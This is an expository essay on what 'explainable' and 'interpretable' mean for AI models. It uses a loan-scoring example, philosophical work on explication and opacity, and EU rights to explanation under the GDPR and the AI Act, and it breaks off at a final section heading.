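# What it means for an AI model to be explainable, and whether the definitions need revising

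## Models, outputs and the parts of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why AI models produce their outputs. Engineers want these explanations to find faults in their models, and people affected by automated decisions want to know the reasons for them. The preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm.

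Researchers have no agreed definition of an explainable model. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, found that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on how to distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable", and many papers define neither word. Any definition must specify what needs explaining and what would explain it, and both depend on how a model works.

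### A lender's model

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, using adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that come from data. The input is a loan application with three *input features*: income, existing debt and years in the current job. The output is a score, and the lender approves every application that reaches a cutoff. A very simple model has one weight per feature. It might add two points for every 10,000 dollars of income, subtract three points for every 10,000 dollars of debt, and add one point for each year in the job, with a cutoff of 5. An applicant who earns 40,000 dollars, owes 20,000 and has two years in her job gets 8 − 6 + 2 = 4 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

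A program set these weights through *training*, without anyone at the lender choosing them. It went through thousands of past loans, the *training data*, each with a label recording whether the borrower repaid, and adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels as closely as it could get them. According to Beisbart and Räz, programmers fully determine the predictions of older, rule-based software, but specify only how a learning program learns to make its predictions.

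If the lender replaces the three weights with a deep neural network, the score comes from many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies one more simple operation and sends the outcome to the next layer. The last layer gives the score. Each step is easy to understand, and a computer can record every weight and every multiplication, but a person who reads the whole record may still have no idea why the score was low.

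Most of the difficulty seems to come from the number of parameters (roughly, weights). Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that conventional models for estimating customer risk had hundreds or thousands of parameters, while large language models have tens or hundreds of billions. He also proposes a test for what makes a model hard to follow, which is to add one suspect property to a model that anyone can follow, such as a small decision tree (a short flowchart of if-then questions), and see whether people can still follow it. By his account, nonlinearity does no harm on its own, since small trees are already nonlinear, and neither do continuous values. Size does, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, however plain each condition is. Different arrangements of the parameters can also be equivalent. By Søgaard's count, a layer of only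 ten elements has more than 3.5 million orderings that all compute the same thing, so it can be hard to tell from two networks' parameters whether the networks compute different things.

A model is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Such a model is commonly called a "black box".

Single neurons now seem to respond to several unrelated things less often than researchers long thought, which weakens another reason for thinking networks unreadable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in a language model add to its output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis, arguing that researchers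 can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

But even when each part of a model is readable, an explanation of its behaviour may need many parts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a single fact wrong. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep, for each fragment of text, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both findings fit Søgaard's diagnosis better than they fit the older idea that neurons are meaningless. For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly aimed to understand whole networks by taking them apart. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has since turned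 towards safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months.

### Four things one might want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add a third part, the explanatory link between the two, and note that most accounts take this link to be causal, meaning that the explanans must have made a difference to the explanandum. The applicant's debt made a difference to her score, but her name did not, because it is not an input to the model.

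With the lender's model there are at least four explananda, and each needs its own explanans.

| Explanandum | The question in the lender's case | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Why did this applicant get 4 points? | Her features, and how the model scores applications close to hers |
| The model's whole behaviour | How does the model score applicants in general? | The function itself, or a summary of it across all kinds of applicants |
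| Why training produced this model | Why does debt cost three points and not one? | The past loans, the training procedure and any random choices in it |
| The pattern in the world | Why do some borrowers fail to repay? | Facts about borrowers, jobs and interest rates |

The rows of the table are easy to confuse. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs, or why some models do so well on new data. These two questions belong to different rows, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

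Suppose that the lender used to charge people in new jobs a higher interest rate, and that they defaulted more often because of the rate. This applicant's score is low partly because she has been in her job for only two years. The model gives weight to job tenure because short tenure was correlated with default in the past loans. Neither fact explains the defaults, which the interest rate caused. A lender who mistook the explanation of the score for an explanation of default would conclude that people who change jobs are unreliable.

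*One output and the whole model.* *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey by Gilpin and colleagues, distinguishes "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" from "What information does the network contain?" It compares an answer to the first question with a trace of a program as it runs, and an answer to the second with a description of the program's data structures. So a request to explain the whole model is ambiguous, because it may concern either the pattern of scores across applicants or what the network stores.

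*The output and the training.* Søgaard has the cleanest argument for keeping these apart, because he finds cases of each without the other. A network with just two weights is easy to follow from input to output. Yet nobody may be able to say how the two weights got their values, because training ran through thousands of examples in small batches, in a random order that nobody kept, and another order might have led to other values. The reverse happens with a very large naive Bayes model, which stores, for each feature, how often it occurs with each outcome. Anyone can work out where a given number in it came from by counting, but nobody can take in how a million such numbers combine into one prediction. (Whether the training data also belongs in the explanation of a single output is a matter of dispute.)

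A more general question about training is why networks perform well on data they were never trained on, when they have enough weights to memorise their examples. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explicitly separates this problem from XAI, because a good answer might do little to make a network's behaviour intelligible to people. Knowing what needs explaining also does not always show where to look for the explanation. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is often unclear in deep learning whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure, the training data or a mixture of them.

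*The model and the world.* People expect a model to teach them something about borrowers because its training data is a sample of the world and inherits some of its structure. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a model does well on new cases to the extent that it has approximated that structure. In the interest-rate example, the model reproduces a real correlation but still misleads about its cause. Beisbart and Räz report an argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that this sort of learning is limited by doubt about how the model relates to the thing it models, rather than by the model's opacity. She thinks scientists can learn about melanoma from a network that identifies it, while knowing rather little about the network.

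### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation concerns one output, and a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that a local explanation holds only for the case at hand, so the explanation for one refusal may not apply to the next. Freiesleben and König describe a trade-off in which someone who wants to hide a model's faults can alter its local explanations while barely changing its overall behaviour, whereas a global summary may be too coarse to show faults in the details. A summary of the lender's network might be correct that job tenure counts for little on average, even if tenure decides nearly every case among applicants with low incomes.

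Explanations also differ in where they come from. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. The three-weight model and a small decision tree are both examples. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the model and the explanation method as the same in such cases. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a model that is too large to follow. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, generates applications close to the real one, collects the network's scores for them and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model is a *surrogate*, which approximates the original in order to explain it.

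Two forms of explanation are common. One is the *feature attribution*, a list of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, the simple model gives this list directly (plus 8 for income, minus 6 for debt, plus 2 for tenure), but for a network, a post-hoc method has to estimate it.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the applicant would have reached the cutoff with 10,000 dollars less debt or one more year in her job.

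### What it takes to revise a definition

Given four explananda and several forms of explanation, "explainable" could mean a good many things, and one may ask whether someone should simply fix its meaning. The standard account of how to do that with a vague word comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called the procedure *explication*. In the wording of 1950 that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, it turns "an inexact, prescientific concept, the explicandum", into "a new exact concept, the explicatum". (The explicandum is a concept in need of sharpening, whereas an explanandum is a fact or event in need of explaining.)

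Before defining a word, one uses examples and informal remarks to specify which use of the word is meant and for what purpose, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". This step matters a great deal for explanations. Freiesleben and König point out that a counterfactual meant to help an applicant get a loan next time should leave out her age, since she cannot become younger, but one meant to help her contest the refusal may well include it.

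Carnap then lists four things to look for in the new concept, each a matter of degree:

- **Similarity to the old concept.** The new concept should preserve the uses that the preliminary step picked out. It need not agree with the old one on every case: everyday speech once counted whales as fish, and biologists did better by taking them out.
- **Exactness.** The rules for applying the concept should be explicit. The move from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees is a gain of this kind.
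- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should be useful for stating general laws, or for connecting the subject to theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** This comes last, and serves to choose between candidates that do well on the rest.

An explication can also produce two concepts. Carnap found that when scientists say evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, P(H | E) above some threshold, or that the evidence has raised its probability, P(H | E) > P(H). Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap's distinction avoids this absurd result because some of the principles hold for one meaning and some for the other. "Explainable" may also combine two meanings that need to be separated.

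Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept serves only "to change the subject" and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. Both have a point in the lender's case. "Explain this decision" combines several questions, and separating them is progress. But a refused applicant who receives a number that satisfies a new technical definition may not have received what she asked for.

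Brun (2016) characterises explication as the re-engineering of concepts for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes it from re-engineering for other purposes. The term "explainable" has to be useful to courts and lenders as well as theorists, so Carnap's fruitfulness test needs to be extended to cover practical use. On Carnap's view, no explicatum is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

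With that allowance, one can apply the four tests to any proposed definition of an explainable model. An explainable model could be defined as one for which a complete record of its computation exists. This definition is exact and simple, but every model on a computer meets it, so it cannot help a lender choose between a small tree and a large network. It is also far from what people ordinarily mean. Alternatively, an explainable model could be defined as one that people feel they understand. This is closer to everyday speech, but it is hard to apply exactly, and a lender could satisfy it with a reassuring story unrelated to how the model produced the score.

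## Explainability, interpretability, transparency and opacity told apart

Researchers who write about explainable models mostly use four words: *opaque*, *transparent*, *interpretable* and *explainable*. "Opaque" and "transparent" are usually opposites, though Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use both words to describe either an AI system or what a person is in a position to know about it. "Interpretable" and "explainable" are more confusing, because one author can use "interpretable" to mean nearly what another means by "explainable".

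### Opaque to whom, and when

Much of the philosophical work on opacity began with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The lender's three-weight model is opaque in this sense to an applicant until she has read and understood the weights.

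A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most computations in simulation science are essentially opaque to humans. He judges by what people can do in practice, so his claim would stand even if someone with unlimited time could check every step.

He gives no general test of relevance. His example is a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader may count as part of the justification and another may find too trivial to matter. Whether a model counts as opaque can therefore depend on what one thinks a person needs to know about it.

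### The rule, the code and the run

Humphreys attributes opacity partly to the speed of computation. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the logs. She attributes opacity instead to size and complexity. She also divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge.

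*Functional transparency* means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used. An applicant who has read the lender's formula has functional transparency, but she may not know how the program handles a blank debt field, or that a clerk typed her income wrongly.

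Creel argues that each kind can occur without the others, and gives examples of problems at each level. Climate modellers add local fixes that work but have no theoretical justification, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared two packages that were supposed to compute the same thing. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, which corrupts the data even if the algorithm and code are sound.

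According to Creel, even a complete trace of a neural network does not give functional transparency, because it does not show how much each neuron contributed or why another network would classify images differently. Her account covers opacity that skilled people face even with full access, so it leaves out two common complaints, that a company is hiding its model and that the user lacks the training to understand it.

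### Lipton's two kinds of interpretability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses "interpretability" to cover both *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training, for example from a written justification or a list of similar past cases. Humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, because they can give reasons for a decision but nobody can describe the brain process that produced it.

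Transparency then has three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that training will always reach one particular solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep networks. (Creel's functional transparency covers both the training procedure and the function that training produces, so these two similar-sounding terms do not match.)

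Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the vagueness spans only several orders of magnitude because human capacities are limited. So no type of model is inherently transparent. A linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability is also less informative than it seems, because a weight can depend on what else the model includes. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems.

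### Rudin and NIST on the remaining pair

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a different distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes that an *interpretable* model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject. For example, a lender might require that more debt never raises a credit score. "Explainable" machine learning, by contrast, keeps the black box and adds a surrogate model to explain it. Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions, partly because she holds that such explanations must be wrong somewhere.

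She denies that one definition of interpretability could suit every field. For tables of meaningful features, though, a common measure is how few parts the model has, and this one can be exact. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin and colleagues use, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of training examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

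A large network with a good post-hoc explanation is interpretable in one of Lipton's two senses, but Rudin would still call it uninterpretable.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST IR 8367, argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements. An *explanation* describes the mechanism that led to an output. An *interpretation* tells someone what the output means, given the system's purpose and the person's own goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

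In Broniatowski's rental example, the explanation of a rejection lists the model's coefficients and shows that the applicant's total falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that she has no rental history and should establish one. He bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, the psychological theory that people store both a precise record of what they see and a simple "gist", and prefer to decide by the gist. Which helps more also depends on the person, since a developer fixing a fault needs details that would confuse most tenants.

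This almost reverses Rudin's vocabulary. If a lender publishes its three-weight formula, Rudin would call the model interpretable because people can see how it works. Broniatowski would call the formula an explanation and say the lender must still give the applicant an interpretation. Atf and Lewis are closer to Rudin. They use "interpretability" for analysing a system's underlying reasoning and "explainability" for describing which factors drove a decision.

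Another 2021 report from NIST lists explainability and interpretability as separate characteristics. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues set out to measure both with psychometric tests. If people's scores on the two vary independently, that would be good evidence for a real psychological difference, though these might not be the best words for it.

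### Five test cases

The cases below are all versions of a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, except for the last.

A decision tree with 10,000 leaves, or end points, contains 9,999 yes-or-no questions. If the tree is well balanced, each application goes through at most 14 of them, because 14 questions can separate 2^14 = 16,384 cases. A person can follow the path to one refusal in about a minute but can't hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to follow a single prediction. Creel objects to judging a model by a single prediction, because a hopelessly tangled program might have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. But the easy path may be all an applicant needs. Rudin describes a loan model with hundreds of alternative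 grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions. The lender only has to show a refused client one that applies to her.

Suppose a model computes a score as 2a − 3b + c, where a, b and c are columns in a file whose labels are missing. The formula is simulatable because a person can easily calculate it by hand, but it is not decomposable, because Lipton's criterion excludes models with anonymous or highly engineered features. Real cases are probably less extreme, but Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks. On Humphreys's definition, whether the formula is opaque depends on whether the meaning of a column is a relevant element of the process. It is relevant for an expert who must decide whether to trust the score, but arguably not for a programmer checking the arithmetic.

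One rule list that CORELS produced predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS rule is public, but if a company had kept it secret, it would be opaque to defendants and clear to the company's staff. Publishing the rule, which fits on one page, would make it clear to defendants too. Rudin calls both complicated models and proprietary models black boxes, and adds that COMPAS may well be a black box only because it is proprietary.

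With 200 levels of income, 100 of debt and 40 of job tenure, a lender could list all 800,000 possible applications in a lookup table and write "approve" or "refuse" next to each. The lender would then decide each application by finding its row and reading the entry. The procedure is fully known and each step is plain, yet a refused applicant learns only that people with exactly her figures get refused. Creel's functional transparency is awkward to apply here, because "find the row and return the entry" is the algorithm, but it is hardly the sort of high-level rule she seems to have in mind.

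The developer of an open-weight language model has published every weight, so nothing about the computation is secret. A standard model with 10 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each fragment of text it produces. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 300 years to work out a single fragment. The model is therefore essentially opaque to humans in Humphreys's sense, and it fails Lipton's test even on the most generous reading of "reasonable".

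The table applies the main criteria to all five. "Insiders" are people with access to the secret rule.

| Criterion | 10,000-leaf tree | Unnamed features | Secret rule | Lookup table | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially opaque to humans (Humphreys's sense) | Not for one output | Only if meaning is relevant | No | Not for one output | Yes |
| Functionally transparent | Doubtful | Yes | To insiders | Only trivially | No |
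| Simulatable for one output | Yes | Yes | By insiders | Yes | No |
| Simulatable as a whole | No | Yes | By insiders | No | No |
| Decomposable | Yes | No | To insiders | Yes | Partly, at best |
| Interpretable in form (Rudin's sense) | For single decisions | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Allows an explanation of the mechanism | Yes | Yes | To insiders | Yes, but an empty one | Only in part |
| Allows an interpretation of the output | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

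Some of these verdicts are debatable, especially the doubtful ones. The last row is the most lenient, because a person can often understand an output, such as a language model's answer, and act on it without knowing anything about the mechanism. Interpretation in Broniatowski's sense is a reasonable requirement for a system, but on its own it provides little information about the model inside.

### What makes a network opaque

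The language model does badly on nearly every criterion, and several of its properties could be responsible. Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why its inputs lead to its outputs, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data. He tests for both kinds of opacity by adding one suspect property to a simple model.

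Small decision trees are evidence against blaming opacity on nonlinearity, the use of functions whose graphs are not straight lines. Søgaard also chains together two nonlinear functions of the kind that neural networks use. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. A reader can work out with little effort that the pair returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. No one could follow a long chain of such functions, but the difficulty would come from its length.

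Another suspected cause of opacity is that the units inside a network don't represent anything in particular. Søgaard replies that science uses many compound quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, so a hidden unit that combines two inputs need not be any harder to understand. Again, the difficulty begins when a unit combines too many things.

He also argues that a network's training history cannot be what makes it inference-opaque. Networks start from random weights, and it is possible, though extremely unlikely, that a random draw produces exactly the weights another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be identical, so they would be equally hard to follow from input to output, even though only one had been trained. Training history does matter for training-opacity, as he showed with his two-weight network.

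Size is the remaining possible source of opacity. Testing the properties separately could miss opacity that they cause in combination. But Søgaard answers that some small models built from units without fixed meanings and trained in batches still count as transparent. He has found no inference-opaque small model in the literature, and offers the bold hypothesis that none exist.

The formula with unnamed features is tiny, yet an expert cannot say why a high value of *a* should count in anyone's favour. That seems to make it a counterexample, but Søgaard could reply that the expert does know why the *model* gave its output, because *a* was high. He already accepts as transparent some clustering methods whose categories match nothing in the world. If he replies this way, his "opacity" concerns whether someone can follow the computation, and missing labels are a different defect.

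The large tree provides a better objection. Søgaard takes size to mean the number of parameters, but a balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 questions for any one output. His definition is about saying why "in general", which protects his claim about the whole model. For a single output, however, the right measure seems to be the number of parts a person has to combine to reach it, not the total number in the model. One of his own examples supports this. A classifier's verdict on a short film review may come down to four positive words outweighing two negative ones, but for a long enough review, the list of words is too long for anyone to keep in mind. The tree uses a tiny part of itself for each output, while a standard dense network uses nearly all of its weights, so there is no short series of steps for a person to follow unless someone finds a shorter summary that is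 also accurate.

### Which distinctions survive

A distinction between two properties is worth keeping if at least one case has one without the other. Secrecy and complexity clearly meet that standard, since the secret rule isn't complex and the open-weight model isn't secret. Publishing a model therefore doesn't make it less complex. The two properties can still reinforce each other. Rudin notes that a simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives companies a reason to make their models complicated.

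A person can follow how the large tree reaches one output without understanding the whole model, so a claim of simulatability has to specify which it means. When the features are unnamed, a person can do the calculation without knowing what its quantities stand for. This example also supports Broniatowski's distinction, because anyone can describe the mechanism but the output is hard to make sense of. The driver who knows to visit a mechanic, but has no idea what is wrong with the engine, supports the distinction with the reverse case.

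Lipton and Rudin are also right to separate a model that people can follow from a model with an explanation added later, whatever terms they use. Creel's concept of run transparency also holds up, though none of the five cases tests it. Her example of a balloon telescope does, because cosmic rays can corrupt the data even when the algorithm and code are faultless.

Neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" has one correct meaning for authors to discover. Rudin and Broniatowski could agree on every fact about the three-weight formula, 2a − 3b + c, and still label it differently. But the choice of label has consequences. If a law required lenders to use "explainable" models and a court read the word in Broniatowski's sense, a lender could comply by using that formula.

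## Definitions that depend on the person and the purpose

A court applying the word "explainable" needs to know who the explanation is for and what that person wants to do with it. On one view, an explanation is always for someone and for some use. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, traces much of the debate to Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of 1980, in which explanations are answers to why-questions and the right answer depends on the situation in which someone asks. On this view, the lender's formula may explain a refusal to a programmer checking the software but not to the applicant.

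### What people ask for and accept

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper he wrote with colleagues, perhaps the most important finding is that why-questions are contrastive. People want to know why P happened rather than Q, the *foil*, which is what they expected. The answer can change with the foil. Suppose a colleague of the refused applicant, with the same income and debt but three years in the job, got a loan (8 − 6 + 3 = 5). If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is her shorter tenure. Suppose also that the lender approved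 her two years ago, when she had just started the job and owed only 10,000 dollars (8 − 3 + 0 = 5). If she asks why it approved her then but refuses her now, the answer is her extra debt. Both answers are correct, and both concern the same 4 points.

Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than open ones because the answer requires knowing only how the two cases differ, not every cause of either. *Explainable AI* credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton (a different Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites evidence that people also prefer contrastive explanations for psychological reasons, and that they tend to ask for one when something seems abnormal. For example, an applicant who expected a loan is more likely to ask why it was refused than one who expected the refusal.

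Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick out one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so telling the applicant that most people with her score default would probably not satisfy her unless the lender could say why they default. Explaining is also social, in that the person explaining adapts the explanation to what she thinks the other person already believes, as she would in conversation. For example, a lender could leave out the meaning of "cutoff" when the applicant works in a bank.

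Miller covers only everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings are a poor guide to explaining a whole model. They also describe which explanations people accept, and people sometimes accept bad ones.

Räz denies that all explanations are contrastive. The applicant might ask which figures led to her score, and he counts the answer as a partial explanation because those figures helped to determine the output. Suppose the lender's file gives her debt as 20,000 dollars when she owes 10,000, and with the right figure she would score 7 and get the loan. Comparing herself with her colleague would lead her to think about tenure, and she would never learn of the mistake. A contrastive question can also take the lender's model for granted. She might ask what change in her circumstances would have reversed the decision, when the better question may be whether the lender should be using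 that model.

### Audience, language and purpose

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) includes the person and the purpose in a formal definition. It defines an *explanation* as a representation of the model in some language, for a particular audience and purpose. It calls a model *explainable* if it has an explanation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience understands, and achieves the purpose.

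The lender could tell the applicant that each 10,000 dollars of debt lowers her score by three points and that she was one point short. This explanation is accurate and she can understand it, and it probably works if the purpose is to help her qualify next time. It would be useless to an engineer who wants to know how the program handles a blank field.

Merry and colleagues also propose a test for whether a whole model is *inherently explainable*. With the three-weight model as the example, it goes as follows:

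1. Draw the model as a graph, with a node for every input, calculation and output, and arrows for the flow of data. The lender's graph has three inputs with arrows into a score.
2. Divide the graph into pieces, and annotate each piece with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that each 10,000 dollars of debt lowers the score by three points, and the evidence is the weight itself. For a more complicated piece, the evidence might be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as deleting the piece to see how the outputs change.
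3. Check that the annotations cover every node (*structural coverage*).
4. Annotate every place where pieces join (*compositional coverage*), because someone who knows what each piece does may still not know whether the model adds or multiplies the results. Here it adds them.
5. Check that the topmost annotation runs all the way from the inputs to the output.

A model is inherently explainable if someone could complete these steps, and it is explained once someone has. A feature attribution may be evidence for a hypothesis about the model, but it is not itself a hypothesis, so by this standard it is not yet an explanation.

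Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors, such as age and smoking, and three terms for interactions between predictors. Their explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four that combine them into groups such as demographics, and one for the whole model. The hypothesis for age is that each extra year raises the risk by 7–8%. The evidence comes from the model's coefficients, since e^0.0756 ≈ 1.078 for women and e^0.0676 ≈ 1.070 for men. They wrote the explanation for academics who know predictive models, so a patient would need a different one.

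The test is less convincing for large models. A regression with 10,000 features works like the lender's formula, but with many more weights. One can annotate each weight and note that the contributions sum to the output. Merry and colleagues admit that this meets the formal conditions, but they call it vacuous because it would hardly help anyone understand a prediction. They think a better explanation may exist if the features fall into meaningful groups, such as lab results and medications. Yet they accept a statement about decision trees that seems just as uninformative, namely that exactly one path fits any input and the prediction is at the end of that path. The lender's lookup table with 800,000 rows could pass in the same way, with an annotation for each row and a note that exactly one row matches. If the regression fails the test, it is because the explanation gives no audience what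 it needs, and the graph does not establish that.

Merry and colleagues argue that most dense neural networks fail the test too. Even a small one, with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, has 336 connections. These form 2^336 possible sets, more than 10^101, and someone would have to find the meaningful ones. But a regression with 336 features has just as many subsets of features, and nobody needs to search through those. Their better argument is that every neuron in a dense network feeds every neuron in the next layer, so nothing marks where one piece ends and another begins. This suggests that a good division would be hard to find, but doesn't prove that none exists. They also describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, which would mean a network could fail it and still be explainable, although one of their formal definitions uses "iff".

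### What a refused applicant can demand in the EU

European law specifies both an audience and a purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case much like the loan applicant's.

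A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had an obvious reason to ask why she was refused.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, sets out what the company must tell her. It must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.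 The explanation is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

In the loan case, the lender would have to tell the applicant that it used an income of 40,000 dollars, a debt of 20,000 dollars and two years in her job, and how each affected her score. She would then notice that the debt figure was wrong. She would not notice the error if the lender told her only that one more year in the job would have been enough to get the loan. So a counterfactual like this seems useful alongside an account of the data used, but should not replace it.

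Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

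Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It may therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score. The lender might have to tell the applicant whether the score determined the decision or only informed the officer, and that her debt was the main reason for the refusal. The wording doesn't obviously require an explanation of how the model computes the score. In that respect it requires less than the GDPR, but it also covers the part of the decision made outside the model.

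It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has applied since then. But that summer an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk. It did not amend or postpone Article 86, which depends on that classification. It also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) On that wording, a private lender that started using its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article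 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

### Persuasive falsehoods and trained audiences

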